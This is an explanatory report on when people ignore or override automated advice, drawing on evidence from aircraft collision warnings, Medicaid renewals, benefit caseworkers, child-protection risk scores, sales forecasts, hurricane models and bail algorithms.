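*What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021) concludes that an incorrect response could lead to a collision in critical circumstances, but that nobody can identify those circumstances until afterwards. Pilots who ignore an advisory and pass the other aircraft safely may therefore wrongly believe that ignoring advisories is safe.

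### Why pilots do not follow advisories

The most common reason pilots give for not following a collision warning is that they can see the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,321 gave details of advisories they had received from TCAS, the collision warning system, in the previous five years. About 15% of these pilots recalled at least one advisory that they could not follow or had not followed precisely. In 45% of the 131 explanations, the pilot had seen or was avoiding the other aircraft. In another 15%, the advisory ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground. Only 5% mentioned distrust of TCAS, and 4% mentioned a conflicting instruction from a controller.

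EUROCONTROL estimated from the survey that pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories, far fewer than in the radar study. A pilot who levels off 15 seconds after an instruction may well remember following it. Pilots may also be reluctant to report breaking a rule, even anonymously.

Pilots who rely on their eyes can misjudge another aircraft's path or look at the wrong aircraft. In an incident that EUROCONTROL describes, TCAS instructed the pilot of a regional jet approaching an airport to climb. The pilot had seen an ultralight aircraft, judged that it was above the jet, and descended to pass beneath it, but the ultralight was 200 feet below. TCAS reversed its instruction when the two aircraft were at the same altitude, and they passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically.

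The cockpit display can also make an advisory look wrong. The crew of a Boeing 777 ignored an instruction to descend because the display showed the other aircraft below them, and the captain later explained that descending had seemed likely to bring the two closer together. The other aircraft was climbing at about 3,300 feet per minute, and the instruction would have taken the 777 beneath it. They passed with 100 to 200 feet of vertical separation. Better training might have helped this crew, since only about 30% of the training that pilots described in the survey covered advisories that require crossing another aircraft's altitude.

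### Can a pilot have good reason to doubt an advisory?

Many advisories are unnecessary in hindsight. In *TCAP*, Airbus engineer Paule Botargues reports that more than half of all resolution advisories in Europe come from situations in which at least one aircraft is about to level off safely. TCAS has no information about the altitude that a controller has assigned to each aircraft. If one aircraft is climbing quickly to 30,000 feet and another is descending quickly to 31,000, TCAS may predict a collision even though both crews intend to level off at those altitudes.

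Those pilots have information that TCAS lacks, which can justify refusing automated advice. But each crew knows only its own intentions, and the assigned altitudes may be wrong. In the 2011 incident over Switzerland, one controller had cleared the A319 to descend to 25,000 feet but had entered 28,000 into the computer, and nobody noticed. TCAS is meant to protect against such errors, and pilots lose that protection if they ignore its warnings because they assume the assigned altitudes are correct.

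Obeying a level-off instruction also causes little disruption. In the radar study, these advisories lasted 28 seconds on average, so a needless one typically delays a climb or descent by about half a minute. Refusing is therefore hard to justify even if real danger is rare. Following an instruction to climb during a landing is more disruptive, because the crew usually has to abandon the approach and try again.

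Pilots receive collision advisories so rarely that they have little chance to develop the alert fatigue common in hospitals. Drozdowski and Michalski found one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, or about one every eight years for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year. Lack of practice in responding to advisories may be as much of a problem as irritation with false alarms.

Some refusals are legitimate. EUROCONTROL estimates that up to 38% of those in its survey may have been justified, including cases where the ground was close, the advisory was too brief or the aircraft was approaching one of two closely spaced runways. It also counted the six pilots who said they did not trust TCAS, assuming that their advisories may have been false. Without them, the figure is about a third. Even when a pilot has a good reason to refuse, IFATCA advises against ever manoeuvring in the opposite direction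 to the advisory, since the other crew may be following a coordinated instruction.

### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus has tried to reduce both unnecessary advisories and poor responses. In 2003, French accident investigators and EUROCONTROL recommended changing how its autopilots approach a target altitude, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Airbus developed TCAS Alert Prevention, which slows the climb or descent when there is a traffic advisory near the target altitude. This often removes the need for a resolution advisory.

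On most aircraft, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a second, newer function that lets the autopilot respond to the advisories that remain while the crew monitors. The autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS has marked as safe, which helps prevent an excessive response. Pilots who prefer to fly by hand can follow guidance bars on their display.

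With this function, the aircraft follows the warning unless the pilot intervenes, so it complies even if the pilot is distracted or undecided. EUROCONTROL considered four safeguards, including better training and stricter enforcement of procedures, and rated only this one highly effective. But the rating came from experts' judgments of hypothetical scenarios.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This shows that pilots are willing to use the autopilot's collision-avoidance function, but not how accurately the aircraft followed the advisories or how they compared with aircraft flown by hand. Many older aircraft lacked the function. In September 2021, it was active on 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, another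 SKYbrary article.

ACAS X, a newer family of systems, aims to give pilots fewer unnecessary advisories. EUROCONTROL explains that ACAS X replaces the hand-written rules with a table of the best action in each situation. A computer calculates the table in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft move, balancing the risk of collision against the disruption that alerts cause. This makes ACAS X somewhat more like learned systems, though the table does not change during flight.

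### Ground-proximity warnings

Terrain warnings do not depend on what another crew does, but they leave just as little time to investigate. The Superjet captain near Jakarta blamed the terrain warning on a faulty database. Such faults are possible, but a needless climb would have done very little harm, so the crew could have climbed first and checked the database afterwards.

Since 2014, many US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. This can save a pilot who is unconscious or too disoriented to respond to a warning. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so the system waits until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft. Intervening earlier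 would interrupt ordinary flying and give pilots a reason to switch it off.

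## When does leaving automation unused harm people who claim benefits?

Leaving automation unused does the most harm when claimants lose a benefit unless somebody acts. In the United States, states have removed millions of people from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for not returning a form. Some of those people qualified according to data the state already held. The harm is less certain when a caseworker ignores a prediction about a claimant, because the prediction may be about something other than what the caseworker has to decide.

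### Renewing Medicaid from existing records

States regularly check whether each person on Medicaid still qualifies. Federal rules require them to first try to do this without the person's help, by checking data such as wage records against the income limit. If the data show that the person qualifies, the state renews their coverage and sends a notice, a process called ex parte renewal. Otherwise, the state sends a form and ends coverage for people who do not return it in time.

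States mostly stopped removing people from Medicaid during the COVID-19 pandemic and began again in spring 2023, a process known as the unwinding. By autumn 2024 they had removed more than 25 million people, about 31% of those whose renewals they had completed. According to *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, by the health-policy institute KFF, 69% of the people removed lost cover for paperwork reasons, and 61% of those who kept it were renewed automatically.

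Of every 100 completed renewals, about 42 were automatic and 27 succeeded after the person dealt with a form. In another 21, the person lost cover over paperwork, and in the remaining 10, the person was found to be no longer eligible. More than a third of the people who needed a manual renewal therefore lost cover even though no one had established that they were ineligible.

Some of them were probably ineligible, or had found other insurance and ignored the form. But KFF's *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker* explains that people also lose cover this way because the state has an old address for them or they don't understand the form. Nobody knows how many still qualified, because the state never finished checking (another case of selective labels). People who return the form within 90 days can usually regain cover without a new application, but they may go without treatment in the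 meantime.

States differed greatly in how much they automated Medicaid renewals. In a survey reported by HealthLeaders, 14 states said their ex parte renewals were partly manual, and two said theirs were still mostly manual. Texas came closest to leaving automation unused. In September 2023, *CMS takes swift action to require states to address Medicaid auto renewal*, from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, reported that automatic renewals in Texas were "barely happening at all" and that the state had already ended cover for between 500,000 and 750,000 children. Texas was also one of five states that removed more than half of the people whose cover came up for renewal. Low automation is unlikely to be the only reason, because states also differed in their eligibility rules and the people they covered.

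Automation increased as the unwinding went on. In a survey covered by Route Fifty's *Lessons learned from the Medicaid unwinding period* (2024), 42 states said they had used federal waivers to support renewals. One waiver let states rely on data from the food-assistance programme. According to KFF's *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?*, automatic renewal rates rose in most states and the share of removals due to paperwork fell in most. That share rose in some states, possibly because they had paused such removals early on.

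### Checking the household instead of the person

Automatic renewal can go wrong. On 30 August 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, warned every state about a programming error. HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* explains that the faulty systems applied automatic renewal to whole families instead of individuals. America's Essential Hospitals, a hospital association, notes that this ignored the different income limits for members of the same household.

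Suppose a family's income is too high for the parents to qualify but low enough for their child, because the limit for children is usually higher. The state has enough data to renew the child's cover, but a faulty system sends the family a form because it cannot renew everybody. The parents know they earn too much, so they throw the form away, and the child loses cover.

Twenty-nine states and Washington, D.C., acknowledged the fault, and almost 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to regain coverage. CMS (2023) said it was helping states repair their systems, and nearly all states had by then adopted at least some of the measures it offered to make renewal easier. The fault caused harm because it stopped states from using correct information and left people to rely on the paper process. Renewing people who no longer qualified would have cost public money but would not have left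 eligible children uninsured.

### The Swiss job-centre trial

Caseworkers can also leave automation unused in individual cases. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a trial that the Swiss government funded in 2005, in which caseworkers could see which programme was likely to help each jobseeker most. Software predicted how many months of stable work the person would have in the year after starting each kind of programme, or after waiting without one. For one sample jobseeker, it predicted 6.7 months after waiting, 6.1 after computer training and 2.7 after a job-search course.

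The researchers randomly chose which caseworkers in each office got access to the predictions. These caseworkers had a one-hour introduction and could still choose any programme. They looked at the predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers, about 15% of those with access, never looked at any.

The predictions had no detectable effect on what caseworkers chose. Within 90 days, 12% of jobseekers in each group had received the software's top recommendation, whether their caseworkers had access to the predictions or, as in the control group, did not. These figures leave out Geneva, where caseworkers ignored the system almost completely. The share who received any option that the software rated among the best was 29% in both groups. Behncke and colleagues also found no clear effect when they estimated the result of actually opening the predictions.

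The control group's choices differed clearly from the software's, so caseworkers had not reached the same conclusions on their own. Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or feared that a national version would limit their freedom to decide. In Canada, front-line staff who saw a similar system as a threat to their jobs helped stop it before anyone used it, and the government deleted the system's database in 2002.

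Because the caseworkers changed so little, the trial could not show whether following the software would have helped anyone find work. Earlier Swiss studies had found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than chance, which left plenty of room for improvement. But when caseworkers were asked about their main goal for low-skilled clients, about 40% named improving the client's personal situation, 35% long-term reintegration and 25% a rapid return to work. Swiss law gave heavy weight to a rapid return and none to personal wellbeing. Some refusals to follow the software may therefore have been mistakes by the law's standard but reasonable given the caseworker's own goals.

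Behncke and colleagues recommended paying caseworkers to follow the predictions during a pilot, so that researchers could learn whether the advice worked. Governments can also take the choice away from caseworkers. Since 1994, US states have ranked new unemployment claimants by their risk of using up their benefits and automatically referred those at highest risk to job services. In Kentucky, claimants randomly assigned to the scheme spent 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits. That result is stronger evidence about the services than about the ranking, but in a Michigan pilot that compared targeted referrals with random ones, targeting improved employment at a reasonable cost.

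An agency can allocate support badly even when its predictions are good. Austria's employment service proposed using predicted job prospects to move support from jobseekers with low prospects to those with medium ones. *Algorithmic Profiling* found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for jobseekers with low prospects, so the change would not have brought the expected gains. The Swiss software was better suited to its purpose because it compared the likely results of different programmes for the same person.

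### Overriding a risk score in child protection

The best field evidence on public servants who are free to override a score comes from child protection rather than benefits. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool uses county records to give the family a score from 1 to 20, and a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to.

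A software fault later made some of the scores wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros for things that had happened. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even if departing from it required approval. Screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to check the score against. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the fault was a mild test of whether people can catch a machine's errors.

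Some of the screeners' doubts came from poor information about the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which screeners had learned little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. It also cites a finding that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that screeners reduced this bias by overriding the tool.

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that the county never meant the tool to work alone. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced it. Beforehand, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children, and the tool narrowed the gap by 3.3 points. The change was concentrated among high-risk reports, where investigation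 was usually the default. Needless investigations and missed cases both became less common for both groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues judged these errors by whether a child was later removed from home, which is itself a decision within the child-protection system. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead a research programme on such tools.

These findings are compatible. Screeners with the tool can do better than screeners without it, and also better than the tool by itself.

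### Is it a mistake not to follow the score?

A randomised trial in a large Colorado county suggests that workers can benefit from a score without doing what it seems to recommend. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. For roughly half of the families, chosen at random, the teams deciding whom to investigate could see a score for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but did not include the new allegation. Teams recorded looking at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

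Children in families with an available score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate is imprecise (*p* = 0.068), but a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Teams investigated no more families overall and did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before, but the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm.

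Counting the high scores that did not lead to an investigation would therefore have wrongly suggested serious under-reliance. A high score meant that a family had a troubling history, but another visit would not necessarily help, and 30% of the children with the top score had already been investigated in the previous year. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to what had changed in the family. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

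Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if teams had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this would have done no better than the teams did with the score, unless an investigation prevented an implausibly large amount of harm. Among children with the maximum score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, compared with 0.1 when they could. The harm therefore came from teams lacking the score rather than overriding it, because requiring them to investigate every such child would have added little once they could see it.

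*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though this could be partly because some children no longer lived with the families that callers had been reporting. The trial still gives a reason to think that withholding a useful score can leave children at risk.

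### Chatbots for caseworkers

Caseworkers who help people apply for benefits may be asked about a dozen or more programmes, so they are often unsure of the answer. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A random quarter of the caseworkers answered unaided and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct.

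Caseworkers who saw the most accurate chatbot suggestions (at least 96% correct) answered 76% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's at first but began to lag once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, a pattern Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". To measure the effect of a single suggestion, they compared answers to 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen an incorrect suggestion.

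| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with an incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The same caseworkers relied on the chatbot both too little and too much. They answered 27% of questions wrong even when it suggested the right answer, and its wrong suggestions halved their accuracy. By their own estimate, they followed suggestions about 70% of the time regardless of the chatbot's quality, and their ratings of its accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04).

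How much each kind of error matters depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose it is right on 85 of 100 questions like these, and caseworkers respond as they did in the experiment. They would get about 23 questions wrong despite correct suggestions, and wrong suggestions would lead them to miss about three that they would have got right unaided. They would get about 65 right overall, compared with 38 unaided and 85 if they accepted every suggestion. By the same arithmetic, the chatbot would help if it was right more than 36% of the time, and above 41% caseworkers would do best by always accepting its answer.

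Real caseworkers can also look things up, which participants in the experiment were asked not to do. A caseworker who checks suggestions against the rules could catch the wrong ones and accept more of the right ones. Only 63% of participants passed an attention check, so some of the missed answers may reflect haste more than distrust. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the study's questions correctly and links to its sources.

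Many caseworkers made little use of Nava's chatbot. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County, some of whom had access to it. About 65% of those with access used it, sending 14 questions each on average, or one a week, and use declined over time. Nava's own staff helped write the report, but these figures are unfavorable to its product. The figures don't show that low use harmed clients, because nobody recorded whether caseworkers who didn't use the chatbot gave wrong answers. A wrong answer could lead a client not to apply, to miss a deduction, or to leave out income and later have to repay money.

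### When automation takes benefits away

Three scandals show why claimants and caseworkers might want less automation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and became largely automated the next year, looked for people who had underreported their income while on benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then honestly reported no income during six months on benefits would appear to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight. The person then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it.

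Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud between 2013 and 2015. When the system found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. It could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud, and penalties reached four times the disputed amount. The agency later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that the system had made alone and concluded that 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in roughly 22,600 other findings, and 44% of those were wrong, which is about half the error rate but still far too high.

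In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority accused parents of fraud and demanded that they repay whole years of benefits, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A risk model helped choose whom to investigate, and it raised the scores of people without Dutch nationality. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Much of the harm came from harsh rules that officials and courts applied, so a more accurate model would not have prevented it.

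The main difference between automatic renewal and these systems is that a mistaken renewal gives somebody a benefit they should not have, while a mistaken debt or fraud finding takes money from people who may have none to spare. Someone who never opens the letter also keeps their cover under automatic renewal, but could acquire a debt under Robodebt or a fraud record in Michigan. Medicaid's paper process removes people who don't reply, so in this respect it resembles the scandals more than automatic renewal does.

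Claimants could appeal in all three countries, but this gave them limited protection. Australian officials kept using income averaging after tribunals had rejected debts based on it, many people in Michigan learned of the accusations against them too late to appeal, and the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until 2019. Testing would have helped more in Australia and Michigan. Comparing a sample of Robodebt's calculations with payslips would have exposed the flaw. Government lawyers had also warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis. Better testing of automatic renewal would have let states find the household fault before it removed almost half a million people.

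Medicaid will soon depend on automatic checks to establish whether people meet a new work requirement. Under a 2025 law, most adults who qualify through the programme's expansion to people with somewhat higher incomes will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or similar activity. The requirement is due to begin in January 2027, although states can seek extra time. States must use data they can obtain, such as payroll records, before asking the person for proof. They must also renew these adults' cover every six months instead of once a year, which doubles the number of renewals at which each person could lose cover because of paperwork.

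A payroll match can safely confirm that someone meets the work requirement, but a missing match is weak evidence that they don't, because payroll records often omit self-employment, casual work and caring for a relative. If the state finds no match, it must give the person 30 days to respond before ending their cover. The Congressional Budget Office expects the requirement to leave about 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018 and used existing data to excuse many people from reporting. About 18,000 of the others lost cover within months, and surveys suggested that most people subject to the rule already worked enough or should have been exempt.

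## Do people make forecasts worse by overriding models?

People often make forecasts worse by overriding models, but the effect depends on what they change and why. Company planners tend to make sales forecasts more accurate when they lower them substantially, and less accurate when they raise them. Hurricane forecasters usually beat individual physics-based models, but since 2025 one AI model has mostly predicted storms' paths better than the forecasters have. In a study of bail decisions, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

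### How to measure an adjustment

In many companies, software forecasts the demand for each product from its past sales. Planners from sales, marketing and production then review the figures and can change them to allow for something the software doesn't know about, such as a promotion. Because the company keeps the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales, researchers can see which forecast was closer. If *S* is the software's forecast, *F* the final forecast and *A* the actual sales, the adjustment changes the percentage error by

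100 × (|*F* − *A*| − |*S* − *A*|) / *A*

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a planner who raises the software's forecast from 600 units to 650 when sales turn out to be 580. The error grows from 20 units to 70, or by 8.6 percentage points as a share of sales. A negative change would mean that the adjustment helped. A planner can also do harm by adjusting in the right direction but too far. If sales had been 620, the software would have been off by 20 units and the planner by 30. Raising the forecast from 600 to 650 helps only if sales exceed 625.

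### Sales forecasts at four companies

The best-known study of these adjustments is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and household cleaning products, but not at the fourth company, a retailer.

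*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that planners adjusted 19% of 66,068 forecasts. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of theirs, while the retailer, which had far more forecasts to make, adjusted 8% in one product group and 14% in another. This table shows the average percentage error for the forecasts that planners changed.

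| Adjustment | Number | Software's error | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% |

Together, the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the error by 3.6 percentage points. If their planners had made only the downward adjustments, the error across the same forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points.

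The averages make the upward adjustments look worse than they were. When planners at the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad adjustments caused much of the harm. Percentage errors also penalise high forecasts more than low ones. Forecasting 200 units when sales are 100 is an error of 100%, but forecasting 100 when sales are 200 is an error of 50%.

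Large adjustments were more likely than small ones to be in the right direction. Sales exceeded the software's forecast after 55% of the smaller half of the manufacturers' upward adjustments and 74% of the larger half. For downward adjustments, the direction was right 63% of the time in the smaller half and 79% in the larger half. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because planners risk embarrassment when they make a big change, so they make one only when they have good information. They suspect that planners make many small changes just to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they discuss early, before they get tired.

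Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor upward adjustments. Colleagues in sales and marketing may encourage planners to overestimate what a promotion will achieve, while planners may be more realistic about bad news. About 34% of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, and another 32% were in the right direction but too large. Planners did not seem to be just expecting a rise too early, because when they raised a forecast in the month after getting the direction wrong, they got it wrong again 43% of the time.

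Some downward adjustments may have helped mainly because the software's forecasts were poor. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than both the software's forecasts and the planners' adjusted ones.

The retailer's upward adjustments were also more reasonable than they look. Its planners often raised a forecast to the level of stock that would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than trying to predict the most likely sales. Like the Swiss caseworkers who had different goals from the law's, they did badly by a standard they were not trying to meet. But they still called the result a forecast, which could mislead colleagues, and they had never worked out how much spare stock was worth holding.

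### Later evidence on sales forecasts

Later data support the main pattern. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, re-analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products, although results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, and downward ones usually helped, particularly large ones.

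The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues, which weakens the usual defence of overrides.

Feedback may not be enough to stop people making needless changes. The 2006 paper cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned a model after seeing its errors, but people seem more forgiving of their own adjustments.

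### Hurricane forecasts in 2025

Hurricane forecasters consult many models, so they have no single figure to override. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of the storm's position and strength for the next five days. Its forecasters use physics-based models, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves, and AI models, which learn patterns from past weather. They also use consensus aids, which combine several models and may correct for those models' past errors.

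The center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the official forecasts with those of a range of models for the same Atlantic storms. This table shows the average error in storm position, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
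| Official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Corrected consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| European model (physics) | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| US global model (physics) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |

The forecasters did better than both physics-based models at every range, and slightly better than the corrected consensus up to four days ahead. But if they had issued DeepMind's forecast, their average three-day error would have been 18% smaller. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's five-day error was 22% smaller than theirs.

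Forecasters still had reason to depart from DeepMind's forecasts in 2025. The model was new, it was not available for the first storms of the season, and they had no long record by which to judge it. Another new AI model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, predicted storms' paths better than the centre's physics-based model but had no skill in predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who trusted its strength forecasts because its path forecasts were good would have badly underestimated some storms.

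### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

By 2026 forecasters had more reason to follow DeepMind's model. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports preliminary figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, where the corrected consensus did best.

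Most of the season's evidence comes from the Pacific. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that ten hurricanes formed in the eastern Pacific and only one, Isaias, in the Atlantic.

Physics-based models initially showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards south-eastern Louisiana, whereas DeepMind's forecast showed it heading for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore on 9 October. On 7 October, the National Hurricane Center's official track was still west of DeepMind's average forecast, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). The next day, the Center's forecasters wrote in *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) that they were relying more on DeepMind and the corrected consensus because these had been their best track guidance that year.

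The forecasters were right to favour the AI over the older models. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab, which found that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead. The physics-based European and US systems predicted landfall at least a day too late. Residents who relied on those systems alone could have misjudged how long they had to evacuate and where the danger was greatest.

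These comparisons can't isolate the value of human judgment, because forecasters already use DeepMind's model to make the official forecast. If the official forecast beats the consensus, the forecasters may have added knowledge of their own or just given more weight to a better model. If it is less accurate than DeepMind's model, the cause may be their judgment or the other models they blended in.

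### Where hurricane forecasters still help

Human forecasters have been especially useful when a storm strengthens quickly. Meteorologists call this rapid intensification and define it as a rise of at least 30 knots in maximum wind speed within 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models available at the time, and did better overall after allowing for false alarms. But DeepMind's model was in use only in 2025, so this is mainly evidence that people improved on older models.

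Forecasters also seem to have kept an advantage over DeepMind in predicting Isaias's strength. The center's director said its blended forecast did better (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is little evidence, and the two had predicted strength about equally well earlier in the season.

Hurricane forecasters sometimes give up accuracy on purpose to keep the official track steady. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and officials can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours, so forecasters move the official track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. In September 2026, for example, DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii at first jumped around much more than the official track, though its average error was considerably lower. Scoring only the error would count this caution as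 a failure, but caution can also harm people in the storm's path if it delays a warning.

### Judges who override bail algorithms

The selective labels problem makes it harder to evaluate judges who override a risk score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) dealt with it by using the more or less random assignment of bail cases to judges. The judges see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others.

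Suppose several judges handle defendants with the same risk score. One judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants assigned to her, and 9 of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another releases 80, and 14 do. If the trend is linear, a judge who released all 100 would see 19 cases of misconduct. Researchers can use that figure as an estimate of the whole group's risk, including the people judges detained. With an estimate for each score, they can work out how the algorithm would have done if it had released as many people as a particular judge. The estimate is most reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

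Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that overrides by most of these judges were no better than random. In the example, about 19% of the defendants would commit misconduct if a judge released some of these defendants at random, and the rate would be lower if the judge had useful information for picking out the safer ones.

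The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. A court that banned all overrides would lose the benefit of its best judges' overrides, but it would gain more by stopping those of the other judges.

### Forecasts of world events

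People forecasting elections, wars or economic figures usually have no standard model to override, so researchers compare human and AI forecasts directly. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) still outperformed the best language model it had tested. The institute projected from past progress that models would catch up around late 2026, with a wide margin of error. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the 2025 ranking is a poor reason to dismiss an AI forecast today.

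People do use AI help when they make forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues let participants consult an assistant based on GPT-4. These participants were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no predictions. An assistant instructed to be overconfident helped by a similar amount. However, an improvement over the control group doesn't show whether participants gave the AI's forecasts enough weight.

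### When does an override carry information?

An override can be based on real information and still make a forecast worse. Suppose planners raise the software's forecast by 100 units whenever they expect a promotion to succeed, and sales in those months exceed the software's forecast by 40. The planners are right that sales will be higher, but their forecast is 60 units too high, while the software's is 40 too low. The company would do best to raise the software's forecast by 40 units instead of 100.

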